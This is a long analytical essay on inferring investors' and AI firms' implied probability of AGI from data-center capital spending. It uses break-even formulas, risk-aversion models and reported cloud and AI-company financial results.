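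If the next dollar would certainly earn a huge return with AGI, a firm's decision not to spend it is strong evidence that the firm thinks AGI is unlikely. If r_A is at least 100 and r_N is at least 0.2, a firm that declines to spend the dollar must put *p* below about 0.8%.

An argument about money not spent shows how much this inference depends on the payoffs. The research group Epoch AI built GATE, a model of how investment in computing leads to automation and economic growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the optimal AI investment for 2025 in the model was $25 trillion. Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, was a commitment of $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho ask why actual investment was so far below the model's optimum.

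Doubt about AI may be one reason actual investment is so far below the model's level. Potlogea and Ho tested this by assuming that investors see a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks. They also assumed that developers capture only part of the value of their research. Together, these assumptions cut the model's initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far more than anyone was spending. Potlogea and Ho also suggest that investors may fear regulation or heavy taxes, dislike unfamiliar risks, or see flaws in the model that its builders have missed.

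GATE can't provide an upper bound on any company's *p*, because it calculates the investment that is best for the whole world, while a company collects only its own share of the gains. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also advises against treating the model's results as precise predictions. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little. Someone more skeptical of AI could take it as evidence that investors don't believe in full automation. The upper bound supports the skeptical reading only if investors have chosen well given their beliefs, which Potlogea and Ho doubt.

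The bounds can change direction. Suppose AGI needs so little computing power that existing data centers lose much of their value, and the last dollar returns 0.7 with AGI but 1.2 without it. The firm then spends the dollar only if *p* is at most 0.2/0.5, or 40%, so the spending gives an upper bound instead of a lower one. An analyst who isn't sure whether AGI would help or hurt the owner must allow for both cases.

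Finally, the two bounds may contradict each other. If the last dollar returns 3 with AGI and 0.5 without it, *p* must be at least 20%. But if the next dollar would return 6 and 0.6, *p* must be at most 7.4%, so no belief satisfies both conditions. Pakes and colleagues found the same contradiction for some of the banks they studied, where one more cash machine would apparently have earned more than the last one installed. They note that uncertainty or errors in the revenue estimates could easily produce such cases. An analyst who finds that no value of *p* fits a firm's capex should likewise check the estimated returns, and whether the firm was free to spend more, before concluding that its executives are irrational.

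## Estimating what the investment returns with and without AGI

R_N, the return on the last dollar spent if AGI doesn't arrive in time, matters most of the four returns in the two bounds, because the lower bound on *p* is zero whenever ordinary demand for AI would repay that dollar. To show that capex implies some belief in AGI, one must therefore first show that the dollar would not be repaid without it.

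### The profit needed to break even

A data center earns back its cost over several years, so it helps to think in terms of yearly gross profit per dollar of capital. Gross profit here means revenue minus running costs such as electricity and staff. It doesn't subtract depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its life. If a dollar of equipment earns the same gross profit *g* at the end of each year for *n* years, and the firm requires a yearly return of *r*, the dollar breaks even when

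*g* = *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ).

For equipment that lasts five years and a required return of 10%, *g* is 26 cents. Getting the dollar back takes 20 cents a year, and the other 6 cents compensate the investor for waiting and taking risk. A firm that requires 15% and expects its chips to last four years needs 35 cents, while one that accepts 8% over six years needs 22 cents. These lifetimes and required returns are illustrative.

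Equipment that earns about 26 cents a year per dollar spent, for five years, justifies its purchase at a required return of 10% even if the firm puts *p* at zero. Equipment that earns less can still justify the purchase if AGI might make up the difference. At 20 cents a year, for example, R_N is 0.76, so if R_A is 3, the firm must put *p* at 11% or more.

Profits may not stay level for five years, because newer chips compete with older ones. If gross profit falls by a fifth each year, the five-year equipment has to earn 38 cents in its first year. Chip rents give some idea of the risk. Nvidia's older H100 chip rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to an index of actual transactions in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53, so using advertised prices would have overstated revenue by more than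 a quarter. In late November the newer B200 rented for an estimated $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Some of that gap exists because the B200 is much faster, but someone who buys one today still can't count on charging the same rent in 2031.

### What AI computing earns now

The cloud businesses are very profitable. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS made $17.8 billion of operating income on $46.0 billion of sales in the third quarter, up from $11.4 billion of operating income a year earlier. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion and its operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reports that Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform,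 grew 48% to $33.2 billion.

Little of the new equipment seems idle. D'Innocenzio reported that Jassy told investors Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and customers are "gobbling it up". Hood said demand still exceeds Microsoft's supply, according to the Chinese financial outlet 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

Free cash flow, the cash left after capex, looks much worse. Fitzgerald calculates that the four biggest spenders' total fell 70% in a year, to $62 billion. But a firm that buys five years' worth of equipment pays for it before earning the revenue it will bring in, so free cash flow would fall during a building boom even if every project eventually made a profit.

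These profits all average over old and new investments. AWS earns money from storage, databases and servers that it bought years ago, and a high profit on those is weak evidence of what new AI chips will return. Comparing the *increase* in profit with recent spending comes closer to measuring the return on the last dollar invested.

Google Cloud's quarterly operating income rose by $7.5 billion over the year, or $30 billion at an annual rate. The growth rates Fitzgerald gives imply that Alphabet's capex was roughly $135 billion in the four quarters to June 2026. If that capex produced the whole increase, each dollar added about 22 cents a year to operating income. Operating income is measured after depreciation, so we add depreciation back to get gross profit. Alphabet says about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment, which generally last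 six years, and the rest to data centers, which last seven to 40. Depreciation is therefore 12 to 16 cents a year per dollar of capex, which brings gross profit to about 34 to 38 cents. This rough estimate is well above the 26-cent threshold.

This estimate could be too low or too high. Much of Alphabet's capex serves Google's search engine and its own AI models, so the cloud business may have earned its extra profit on a smaller investment. But some of that profit may have come from software, from better use of older servers, or from high prices that will fall once supply catches up with demand.

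A similar calculation for AWS can use Jassy's sales forecast. Growth of 40% in each of the next two years would add about $177 billion to annual sales. At the current profit margin of 39%, operating income would rise by $68 billion a year. If AWS kept investing at its third-quarter rate, it would spend about $409 billion over the two years, and each dollar would add 17 cents to yearly operating income. If it spent 50% more, each dollar would add 11 cents. With the same allowance for depreciation as for Alphabet, gross profit would be between 23 and 33 cents per dollar invested.

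That range includes the 26-cent threshold. At 23 cents, R_N would be about 0.87 for five-year equipment discounted at 10%, and *p* would have to be at least 6% if R_A is 3. At 33 cents, there is no lower bound on *p*. Buildings last longer than five years, which favors the higher figure. But Jassy's forecast may already include some chance of AGI, in which case it overstates R_N.

The cloud companies' customers raise a harder problem, because some of them are betting on something like AGI themselves. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing and equipment. It cannot cancel $441 billion (70%) of these, and it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it went public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total commitments at roughly $800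 billion. He reads the company's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, which Anthropic says it must achieve or lose to its rivals. If no company achieves this, Anthropic might still honor its contracts, but a cloud company can't assume it will when estimating R_N.

Anthropic's revenue from its own customers is better evidence of ordinary demand. Tully reports that Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing, whereas at the end of 2025 it earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. In the third quarter its revenue was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. These customers are paying for what the models can already do. Still, the commitments equal nine to twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic will have to grow a great deal to use what it has ordered.

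OpenAI's results are weaker. Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). It also had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, but part of that loss pays for developing future models, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI loses money on its current ones. OpenAI's stalled revenue and some of Microsoft's figures are reasons to be wary of extending the past year's growth rates into the 2030s. Microsoft's new commercial bookings fell 12% from a year earlier, when one very large Azure order had inflated them. Its contracted revenue was still up 73% over the year, at $677 billion, but that was about the same as the $678 billion it reported in July.

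The case for a high R_N is weaker still for Meta, which has no established cloud business from which to estimate what its computing can earn. Meta told investors that its Muse models are currently expensive to run. It expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year and to profit from them once they bring in revenue "at scale". An outsider who doubts that plan could defend an R_N well below 1, though better advertising might repay some of the spending. For Amazon and Alphabet, current evidence doesn't rule out an R_N of 1 or more, so their capex alone gives no positive lower bound on *p*.

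### Can only AGI justify the spending?

Cahn reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. A year earlier, he had asked whether AI could earn the hundreds of billions of dollars needed to pay for its data centers. By 2025, people in the industry were discussing data centers that would draw 100 or even 250 gigawatts, and he wrote that "nothing short of AGI" would justify what they were proposing for the next decade. He accepted that AI products were selling well but argued that no product then on sale could grow enough to repay investment on that scale.

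Cahn thought Microsoft and Amazon were mostly trying to sell existing AI more widely, while Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave were going "all in" in a way that only AGI could explain. He then imagined two curves, one showing the probability of AGI implied by total data center capex and the other showing the probability implied by scientists' reasoning. He thought the curves were moving apart, because spending was rising while prominent researchers were pushing back their forecasts.

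Revenue has since grown faster than Cahn's argument suggested it could. He put ChatGPT's annualized revenue at more than $12 billion and Anthropic's at more than $5 billion. A little over a year later, OpenAI's annualized revenue is $50 billion and Anthropic's, based on its latest quarter, is $67 billion. Amazon, which he thought was pursuing ordinary adoption, has the largest capex budget of the four biggest spenders.

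A reader of Cahn's essay made the case for AI agents that fall short of AGI. If such agents cut the world's $55 trillion wage bill by 1% and raise its $110 trillion of output by 3%, the gain is about $3.9 trillion a year. The companies that own the data centers would keep only part of it, and how much they need depends on how long the boom lasts. If they spend $1 trillion a year on equipment that lasts five years, they will eventually have $5 trillion of it in service. At 26 cents per dollar of equipment, they need $1.3 trillion of gross profit a year, or about a third of the gain. That is a large share for competing sellers to keep, so Cahn may be right about a decade of such spending, though his argument is weaker for a single year.

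Even if current products can't repay the investment, AGI isn't the only alternative. Return to the $10 billion data center, which returns $3 per dollar with AGI and 50 cents without it. Now split the world without AGI in two. In one version demand for AI is weak and the data center still returns 50 cents per dollar. In the other, demand is large but ordinary: most offices use AI agents all day, nobody builds AGI, and the data center returns $1.50. Let *q* be the owner's probability of large ordinary demand. The owner builds if

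3*p* + 1.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *p* − *q*) ≥ 1,

which simplifies to 2.5*p* + *q* ≥ 0.5.

If the owner rules out large ordinary demand, *p* must be at least 20%, as before. If *q* is 20%, *p* must be at least 12%, and if *q* is 40%, at least 4%. An owner who puts *q* at 50% would build even if *p* were zero. Two executives could approve the same data center, one because of a 20% chance of AGI and the other because of a 50% chance that AI becomes about as useful as the spreadsheet and the search engine combined. Capex would be the same in both cases, so total capex can't determine a "market-implied AGI probability".

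Cahn in effect claims that even large ordinary demand wouldn't repay the investment. Suppose he is right, and the data center returns 90 cents per dollar when ordinary demand is large. An owner who is sure of large demand if AGI doesn't arrive then needs a *p* of 4.8% to break even, because AGI has to make up a loss of only 10 cents. Cahn's claim would therefore show that *p* is above zero, but to show that *p* is high, he would also have to show that the loss without AGI is large.

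Some skeptics of AGI argue that investors, including the optimists on Wall Street, are pricing in only ordinary software gains, such as faster office work, easier online shopping, automated customer service and help with programming. Some of Microsoft's latest results fit this description. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of customers paying by usage for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, grew by more than 75% in a quarter.

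This view explains the spending without appealing to AGI, but it doesn't show that investors think AGI is unlikely. If office software alone would earn back the cost of a data center, the data center is worth building at any *p*. Evidence that investors doubt AGI would have to come from projects that firms turned down and that would be profitable only with AGI.

### What limits the profits from AGI

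AGI could be very valuable to the world but earn only modest profits for the owners of today's data centers. R_A measures only what the owners keep, before any adjustment for what a dollar is worth to them after AGI.

Competition is the most obvious limit. According to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's earnings call, Jassy expects six to eight frontier models of similar quality within two to three years. If several companies reach AGI at about the same time, customers can choose the cheapest, and prices could fall toward the cost of running the models. Open-weight models, which developers publish for others to download and run, add to the pressure on prices. Amazon already offers some from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

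Falling model prices could ruin a data center owner that sells access to its own model while increasing demand for Amazon's chips, because even an open-weight AGI has to run on computers. Amazon's R_A depends mainly on whether computing stays scarce. If rivals can build data centers quickly, they will compete away its profits too.

Governments could also take a share of the returns. A country where AI does most of the work would lose much of its wage tax revenue, and might tax data centers heavily or take them over. Suppose the $10 billion data center would return $3 per dollar with AGI, but the owner thinks there is a 30% chance that the government would then seize it without compensation. R_A falls from 3 to 2.1, and the lower bound on *p* rises from 20% to 31%.

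Finally, AGI could soon make today's chips obsolete by designing much better ones, or it could arrive when they are nearly worn out. For example, equipment that lasts five years might earn 15 cents a year per dollar invested without AGI and $1 a year with it. At a required return of 10%, the equipment returns $3.79 if AGI arrives on the first day, but only $1.10 if it arrives after four years. The owner would need a *p* of 13% to buy the equipment if AGI could come only on the first day, and 82% if it could come only after four years.

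All these limits raise the lower bound on *p*, because a firm that would gain less from AGI but lose the same amount without it can justify investing only if it thinks AGI is more likely. The table shows the minimum *p* for several illustrative returns.

| Return with AGI (R_A) | Minimum *p* if R_N is 0.5 | If R_N is 0.8 | If R_N is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 2% | 0 |
| 3 | 20% | 9% | 0 |
| 2 | 33% | 17% | 0 |
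| 1.5 | 50% | 29% | 0 |
| 1.1 | 83% | 67% | 0 |

A skeptic might say both that the data centers will lose money without AGI and that competition will eat up the profits if AGI arrives. If both are true and the executives know it, they must be very confident of AGI to keep building. The skeptic could reply that the executives have misjudged the profits, but then the analyst should use the returns the executives expected, which may have been much higher.

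A safe lower bound uses the highest plausible R_A, so the mere possibility that competition or taxes will reduce profits is not enough to raise it. The analyst needs a reason to think that profits could not exceed some limit. For a firm whose R_N is at most 0.8, a convincing argument that R_A is at most 3, rather than 10, would raise the minimum *p* from 2% to 9%. For a cloud company whose R_N might be 1, the minimum would still be zero.

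## Allowing for risk attitudes and for the value of money after AGI

The bounds so far assume that the owner of a data center cares only about the average result. Real owners may dislike risk or seek it, and a dollar may be worth more or less to them once AGI exists. If owners dislike risk, the lower bound on *p* still holds, but the upper bound can disappear. A change in the value of money can weaken either bound.

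### What caution does to each bound

A risk-averse firm prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. It turns down a data center that would only break even on average, so if it builds one, it must expect to do better than that. The break-even *p* is therefore still a minimum. For the $10 billion data center that returns $30 billion with AGI and $5 billion without it, that minimum is 20%. The cautious firm that counts each dollar lost as three needs 43%, which is above the minimum.

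A refusal is harder to interpret, since a firm may turn down a project because it doubts AGI or because it dislikes risk. The second $10 billion data center would return $20 billion with AGI and $4 billion without it. The cautious firm turns it down at any *p* up to 64%, and a firm that weighs each dollar lost as heavily as 20 dollars gained turns it down at any *p* up to 92%.

If the cautious firm builds the first data center and turns down the second, its *p* is between 43% and 64%, which doesn't overlap with the bold firm's range of 20% to 37.5%. An outsider who knows only that a firm's caution lies between these two firms' can conclude only that its *p* is between 20% and 64%. With no limit on how cautious the firm might be, the range is 20% to 100%.

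The algebra shows why this holds for any degree of caution. Let *u*′(W) be the value to the owner of one more dollar when the owner's wealth is W, and let W_A and W_N be the owner's wealth with and without AGI. The firm spent its last dollar, so

*p* × (R_A − 1) × *u*′(W_A) ≥ (1 − *p*) × (1 − R_N) × *u*′(W_N).

An extra dollar is worth less to a risk-averse owner the richer they are. If AGI makes the owner richer, *u*′(W_A) is no larger than *u*′(W_N), and the inequality can hold only if *p* × (R_A − 1) is at least (1 − *p*) × (1 − R_N), which is the original lower bound. For the next dollar, which the firm didn't spend, the inequality is reversed. The upper bound then depends on the ratio of *u*′(W_N) to *u*′(W_A), and risk aversion alone puts no upper limit on that ratio.

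### How far caution can move the estimate

Economists often describe caution with a single number, γ (gamma), the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If γ is constant, the value of an extra dollar to an owner with wealth W is *u*′(W) = W^(−γ). At γ = 0 the owner is risk-neutral. Doubling the owner's wealth cuts the value of an extra dollar to a half at γ = 1, a quarter at γ = 2 and an eighth at γ = 3.

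As an illustration, a firm invests half its wealth in AI equipment and keeps the rest in cash. Each dollar of equipment returns $4 with AGI and 20 cents without it, so the firm gains $3 or loses 80 cents per dollar invested. If it starts with wealth of 1 and invests a fraction *x*, it ends with 1 + 3*x* or 1 − 0.8*x*. The first-order condition for the best choice of *x* is

3*p* × *u*′(1 + 3*x*) = 0.8(1 − *p*) × *u*′(1 − 0.8*x*).

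With *x* at one half, the firm ends with 2.5 or 0.6. Substituting these and rearranging gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (0.8 / 3) × (2.5 / 0.6)^γ.

The table shows the *p* that this equation implies, and the *p* for a firm that invests only a tenth of its wealth at the same returns.

| γ | Implied *p* if the firm invests half its wealth | If it invests a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 21% |
| 1 | 53% | 27% |
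| 2 | 82% | 35% |
| 3 | 95% | 43% |

A risk-neutral firm with these returns would invest everything if its *p* were above 21% and nothing if it were below, so it would invest only part of its money if it were indifferent. Every risk-averse firm in the table has a higher *p*. An analyst who knew the exact returns but nothing about γ could conclude only that *p* is at least 21%.

Caution matters much less when a firm bets a small part of its wealth. Alphabet was still worth more than $3 trillion after its shares fell in October, and its planned capex for 2026 is about $200 billion, or roughly 6% of its value. But much of that value depends on AI, and Alphabet is spending for several years in a row, so 6% understates what it has at stake. Alphabet's shareholders can protect themselves against its mistakes by owning other companies, but that helps less if the whole industry builds for AGI and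 AGI doesn't come.

The experiment by Bellemare and colleagues, described earlier, gives a little evidence on whether risk attitudes drive such choices. After the investment game, they measured participants' attitudes to risk with a series of lotteries and found no significant relationship between those attitudes and who had invested. But senders who kept their money had believed the chance of getting nothing back was 48% on average, compared with 25% among those who invested. The result is a poor guide to companies that bet a large share of what they own, because the stakes were $6, a tiny part of most people's wealth, and γ should hardly matter for such small amounts.

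One year's capex is also a single choice, so it doesn't show how investment would change with prices and wealth. *The Identification of Beliefs from Asset Demand* (Kübler and Polemarchakis, 2017) gives conditions under which an investor's choices at varying prices and levels of wealth reveal both beliefs and attitudes to risk.

### Owners who gain from taking risks

The lower bound fails if the owner likes risk. Limited liability can make even an owner who doesn't like risk act as if they do, because shareholders can lose what they put into a company but don't have to pay its remaining debts.

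Suppose a separate company builds the $10 billion data center with $2 billion from its owners and $8 billion of borrowed money. Ignoring interest, the owners repay $8 billion if AGI arrives and keep $22 billion, for a gain of $20 billion. If AGI doesn't arrive, the lenders take the $5 billion the data center earns, and the owners lose only their $2 billion. The owners therefore build at any *p* above 2/22, or 9%, rather than 20%.

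The lenders lose $3 billion without AGI. If they had the same *p* as the owners, they would charge enough interest to cover the expected loss, and the minimum would return to 20%. The minimum is lower only if the lenders are more confident of AGI, have misjudged the loan, or have another company's promise to pay. Alphabet has guaranteed payments for other companies' data centers, which shifts the risk to Alphabet. An analyst should then estimate Alphabet's belief instead of the building owner's.

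Limited liability also affects how to read the contracts of Anthropic, whose computing commitments were more than five times its cash before it went public. Some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, and missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other agreements. If demand collapsed, the shareholders could lose everything they had invested, but the suppliers would bear the rest. The total of the commitments therefore overstates what the shareholders are betting. (The danger of default also limits how much a firm can borrow, but that is a constraint on its choices and doesn't make it like risk.)

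Companies can also leave other people to bear the cost of accidents. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Suppose the $10 billion data center runs an AGI that has a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage would be $100 billion, far more than the owner could gain, so an owner who had to pay for it all would never build. But if the owner is a company with no other assets, an accident only reduces its return from $30 billion to zero. R_A then falls from 3 to 2.7, and the company builds if *p* is at least 23%. Its decision to build is evidence that it takes AGI seriously, but not that it thinks AGI is safe.

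A founder who controls a company, as Zuckerberg controls Meta, can take risks that other shareholders would reject. Someone who cares more about winning the race to AGI than about losing money might count each dollar gained as two, and would then build the data center at any *p* above 11%.

Anthropic separates control from money more sharply. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders but no right to Anthropic's profits. A company that the seven co-founders set up holds this share. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of Anthropic's directors. Mowshowitz expects the founders to stay in charge anyway,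 because they can overrule the trust with the employees' support.

Money is only part of what Anthropic's decision-makers care about. They might build a data center that loses money on average because they think it makes AGI safer, and a lower bound on their beliefs about AGI that counts only the money would then be too high. But a founder who controls a company may also take less risk, because someone whose whole fortune is in one company's shares has more reason to be careful than a diversified investor.

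### Building as insurance against AGI

Homeowners buy fire insurance even though it costs more than it pays out on average, because it pays out when they most need the money. A company can buy data centers for the same reason. This is hedging, the other case in which the lower bound fails.

Consider a company that sells software to office workers and would lose much of its business if AGI replaced them. Suppose the company would be half as rich with AGI as without it, and its γ is 2. An extra dollar is then worth four times as much to the company with AGI. If the $10 billion data center is small compared with the company's total wealth, the company builds when 20*p* × 4 is at least 5(1 − *p*), which means *p* is at least 6%. At γ = 3, the minimum falls to 3%. Greater caution therefore lowers the minimum *p* for this company, whereas it raised the minimum for the firm that AGI would enrich.

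Losses that a data center *prevents*, such as customers lost to a rival, already count toward R_A, so an analyst shouldn't count them again as hedging. A hedge compensates the owner for losing the old business but doesn't prevent the loss.

To rule out hedging, an analyst has to show that AGI would leave the owner richer overall. This is easiest for a company that mainly rents out computing, as long as computing stays scarce. It is harder for Microsoft, which sells both computing and office software, and for Alphabet, if AI agents would reduce the number of people who see Google's search ads.

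### What a dollar is worth after AGI

A traveler with no family turns down a $1 ticket that pays $1 million if she dies in a plane crash. She would have no use for the money if she died, so her refusal hardly shows that she thinks her plane can't crash.

Decision theorists call preferences state-dependent when the value of a prize depends on which state of the world occurs, even if the person is equally rich in each. AGI could make money more or less valuable. A dollar might buy treatments that add decades of healthy life, or it might matter little because everyone already has what they need. Cheaper goods justify assigning a higher value to money only if the analyst has not already adjusted R_A for lower prices.

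Let *m* be the value of a dollar with AGI relative to a dollar without it. For a risk-neutral firm with the returns in the γ example, the first-order condition becomes

3*p* × *m* = 0.8(1 − *p*).

If *m* is 1, *p* is 21%, as before. If *m* is 0.1, the same investment implies a *p* of 73%, and if *m* is 10, it implies a *p* of 2.6%. Doubling *m* has the same effect on the firm's decision as doubling the odds of AGI, so we can infer from the investment only the odds of AGI multiplied by *m*, the value of a dollar with AGI relative to its value without AGI.

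The effects of risk aversion and of the value of money after AGI can also cancel out. A firm that invests half its wealth, with γ = 1 and *m* ≈ 4.2, has a *p* of 21%, the same as a risk-neutral firm with *m* = 1, so an outsider could not tell the two firms apart from this investment.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory infers people's probabilities from their choices between bets, assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. The economist Jacques Drèze dropped that assumption and found that choices can reveal more if people can influence which state occurs, because their efforts show which state they prefer.

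*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) proposes another solution, which uses both a person's actual preferences and the preferences they would have if the states had specified hypothetical probabilities. An analyst could ask a risk-neutral executive to imagine that the chance of AGI is 50%, and then ask what gain with AGI would make up for losing $1 without it. If the executive says $10, *m* is 0.1. The analyst can then combine that figure with the firm's real investment to get a *p* of 73%.

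*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (*Management Science*, 2000) points out a technical weakness in this method: the 1983 theory depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probability, so it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Karni and Schmeidler (1980) offer a better alternative in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*. The later version, published under the same title in 2016, uses people's choices between acts together with their preferences between lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize, such as even odds of a world with AGI and $1,000 or a world without AGI and nothing. The resulting probabilities are unique for states in which the person prefers some prizes to others, so if money were worthless after AGI, no bet paid in money could reveal how likely the person thought AGI was.

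All these solutions require evidence beyond ordinary investment decisions. Nobody can offer Zuckerberg a real choice between worlds, and he would have nothing at stake in answering a hypothetical question.

The option of spending money now does limit how low *m* can be. The 73% figure applies if the firm would otherwise keep its dollar as cash, which would lose value along with all other money when AGI arrived. But a company can pay the dollar to its shareholders, who can spend it today. If *m* is 0.1, a return of $4 with AGI is worth only 40 cents to them, and the return without AGI is 20 cents, so they would rather have the dollar now at any *p*. The investment can be worthwhile to them only if *m* is at least 0.25.

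### What AI companies have told investors

OpenAI warned investors on its website that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play" after AGI, according to NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?*. It also told them they could lose their whole investment, and advised them to think of it as something like a donation. The warning about money is as compatible with an *m* of 10 as with an *m* of 0.1, though NDTV took it to mean money might become obsolete.

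Investors were still willing to buy OpenAI stock. NDTV reported that SoftBank was leading a funding round that valued the company at $300 billion, while current and former employees were selling $6 billion of stock at a $500 billion valuation. Buyers who wanted a profit presumably thought that money would keep much of its value after AGI or that OpenAI could do well without AGI. The sellers may have wanted to enjoy their money before AGI arrived, but people with most of their wealth in one company often sell some shares anyway.

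OpenAI's leaders have also worried that the returns might be too large. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as suggesting in 2020 that a successful company might capture "all future value in the universe", which he thought no single group of investors should have. The for-profit company that OpenAI set up in 2019 capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and gave anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. An investor who expected to reach that cap with AGI and lose everything without it would have needed a *p* of only 1%. The cap limits R_A but not *m*, so a hundredfold return could still be worth very little. OpenAI has since changed its structure through a recapitalization, which its chairman announced was complete in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor).

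Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, quotes a Reuters report that Anthropic is betting on AI to transform the economy more than industrialization, electricity and the internet did. He argues that buying Anthropic's shares makes sense only for someone who believes the company is about to build a godlike superintelligence. But if that outcome would pay enormous sums and money kept its value, a buyer would need to give it only a small chance. A skeptic might also buy the shares because Anthropic's current products are selling well.

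Extinction is the most extreme reason for money to lose its value. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. If, for illustration, that is the probability of extinction given AGI, and a dollar otherwise keeps its normal value, then *m* is between 0.75 and 0.9, and the implied *p* in the risk-neutral example rises from 21% to between 23% and 26%. The change is small because investors lose nothing by having invested if humanity goes extinct, since cash would be useless too.

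Anthropic also told investors that AI could concentrate wealth and power. That might make a dollar more valuable to its owner, because the dollar would buy more influence, or might lead governments to take the dollar away, which would lower R_A. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and they rarely say how likely each one is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

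None of these statements puts an upper limit on *m*, so an analyst has to assume an upper limit to get a lower bound on *p*. For a risk-neutral owner of the $10 billion data center, the minimum *p* falls from 20% to 11% if *m* could be as high as 2, and to 2.4% if *m* could be as high as 10.

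## Allowing for limited supply, limited finance and competition

The upper bound on *p* comes from money a firm chose not to spend, so it holds only if the firm could have spent it. In the earlier example, a bold firm builds one $10 billion data center but not a second, which would return $20 billion with AGI and $4 billion without it. If the firm was free to build both, its *p* is at most 37.5%. If it wanted the second one but couldn't get the chips, the electricity or a loan, its *p* could be as high as 100%.

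The lower bound still holds when supply or finance is limited, because the firm chose to spend the last dollar it invested. Competition is a bigger problem for the lower bound, since a firm may reluctantly build a data center to keep up with its rivals.

### What it costs to get around a shortage

Few shortages are absolute. A firm that can't get power from the grid can buy its own generators, and a firm that can't borrow can sell shares at a low price. Suppose that after such measures each extra dollar's worth of capacity would really cost the firm *c* dollars. If the firm turns it down, then

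*p* ≤ (*c* − r_N) / (r_A − r_N).

For the second data center, r_A is 2 and r_N is 0.4, which gives these bounds:

| Cost of an extra dollar's worth of capacity (*c*) | Upper bound on *p* |
|---|---|
| $1.00 | 37.5% |
| $1.20 | 50% |
| $1.50 | 69% |
| $2.00 or more | 100% |

An analyst therefore needs to know how much it would have cost the firm to get around the shortage.

Overcoming a shortage of electricity may add only modestly to the cost of computing. Anthropic told investors that access to power can limit the expansion of data centers, and then reportedly took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators for $3.4 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal*, 2026). *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) describes the deal as the largest of its kind. That is $2 billion per gigawatt. Amodei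 has estimated that a gigawatt of computing costs $10–15 billion a year, so over five years the generators would add 3% to 4% to the cost, before fuel. At *c* = 1.04, the upper bound in the example rises only from 37.5% to 40%.

But paying more doesn't always speed up delivery. Anthropic took over existing orders, which suggests that new ones would have taken longer to fill. If no supplier can deliver in time at any price, investment implies no upper bound.

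### Which limits mattered in late 2026

Microsoft was short of equipment. It spent $45.2 billion on capex from July through September, below its forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, 2026). It had expected to get more computing from outside suppliers, but some contracts for AI chips slipped into the first half of 2027 (金融界, *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元*, 2026). Microsoft expects its capex to grow faster once the delayed capacity arrives. IREN, a specialist cloud firm, has also moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027 (EconoTimes, *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries*, 2026).

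Microsoft doesn't seem to have been short of money. The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) describes a widening financial divide among the biggest AI spenders, with Microsoft among the financially comfortable companies. The missing $5 billion therefore gives no upper bound on what Microsoft's executives believe about AGI. An earlier decision not to order more would be better evidence, if suppliers could have filled a larger order in time.

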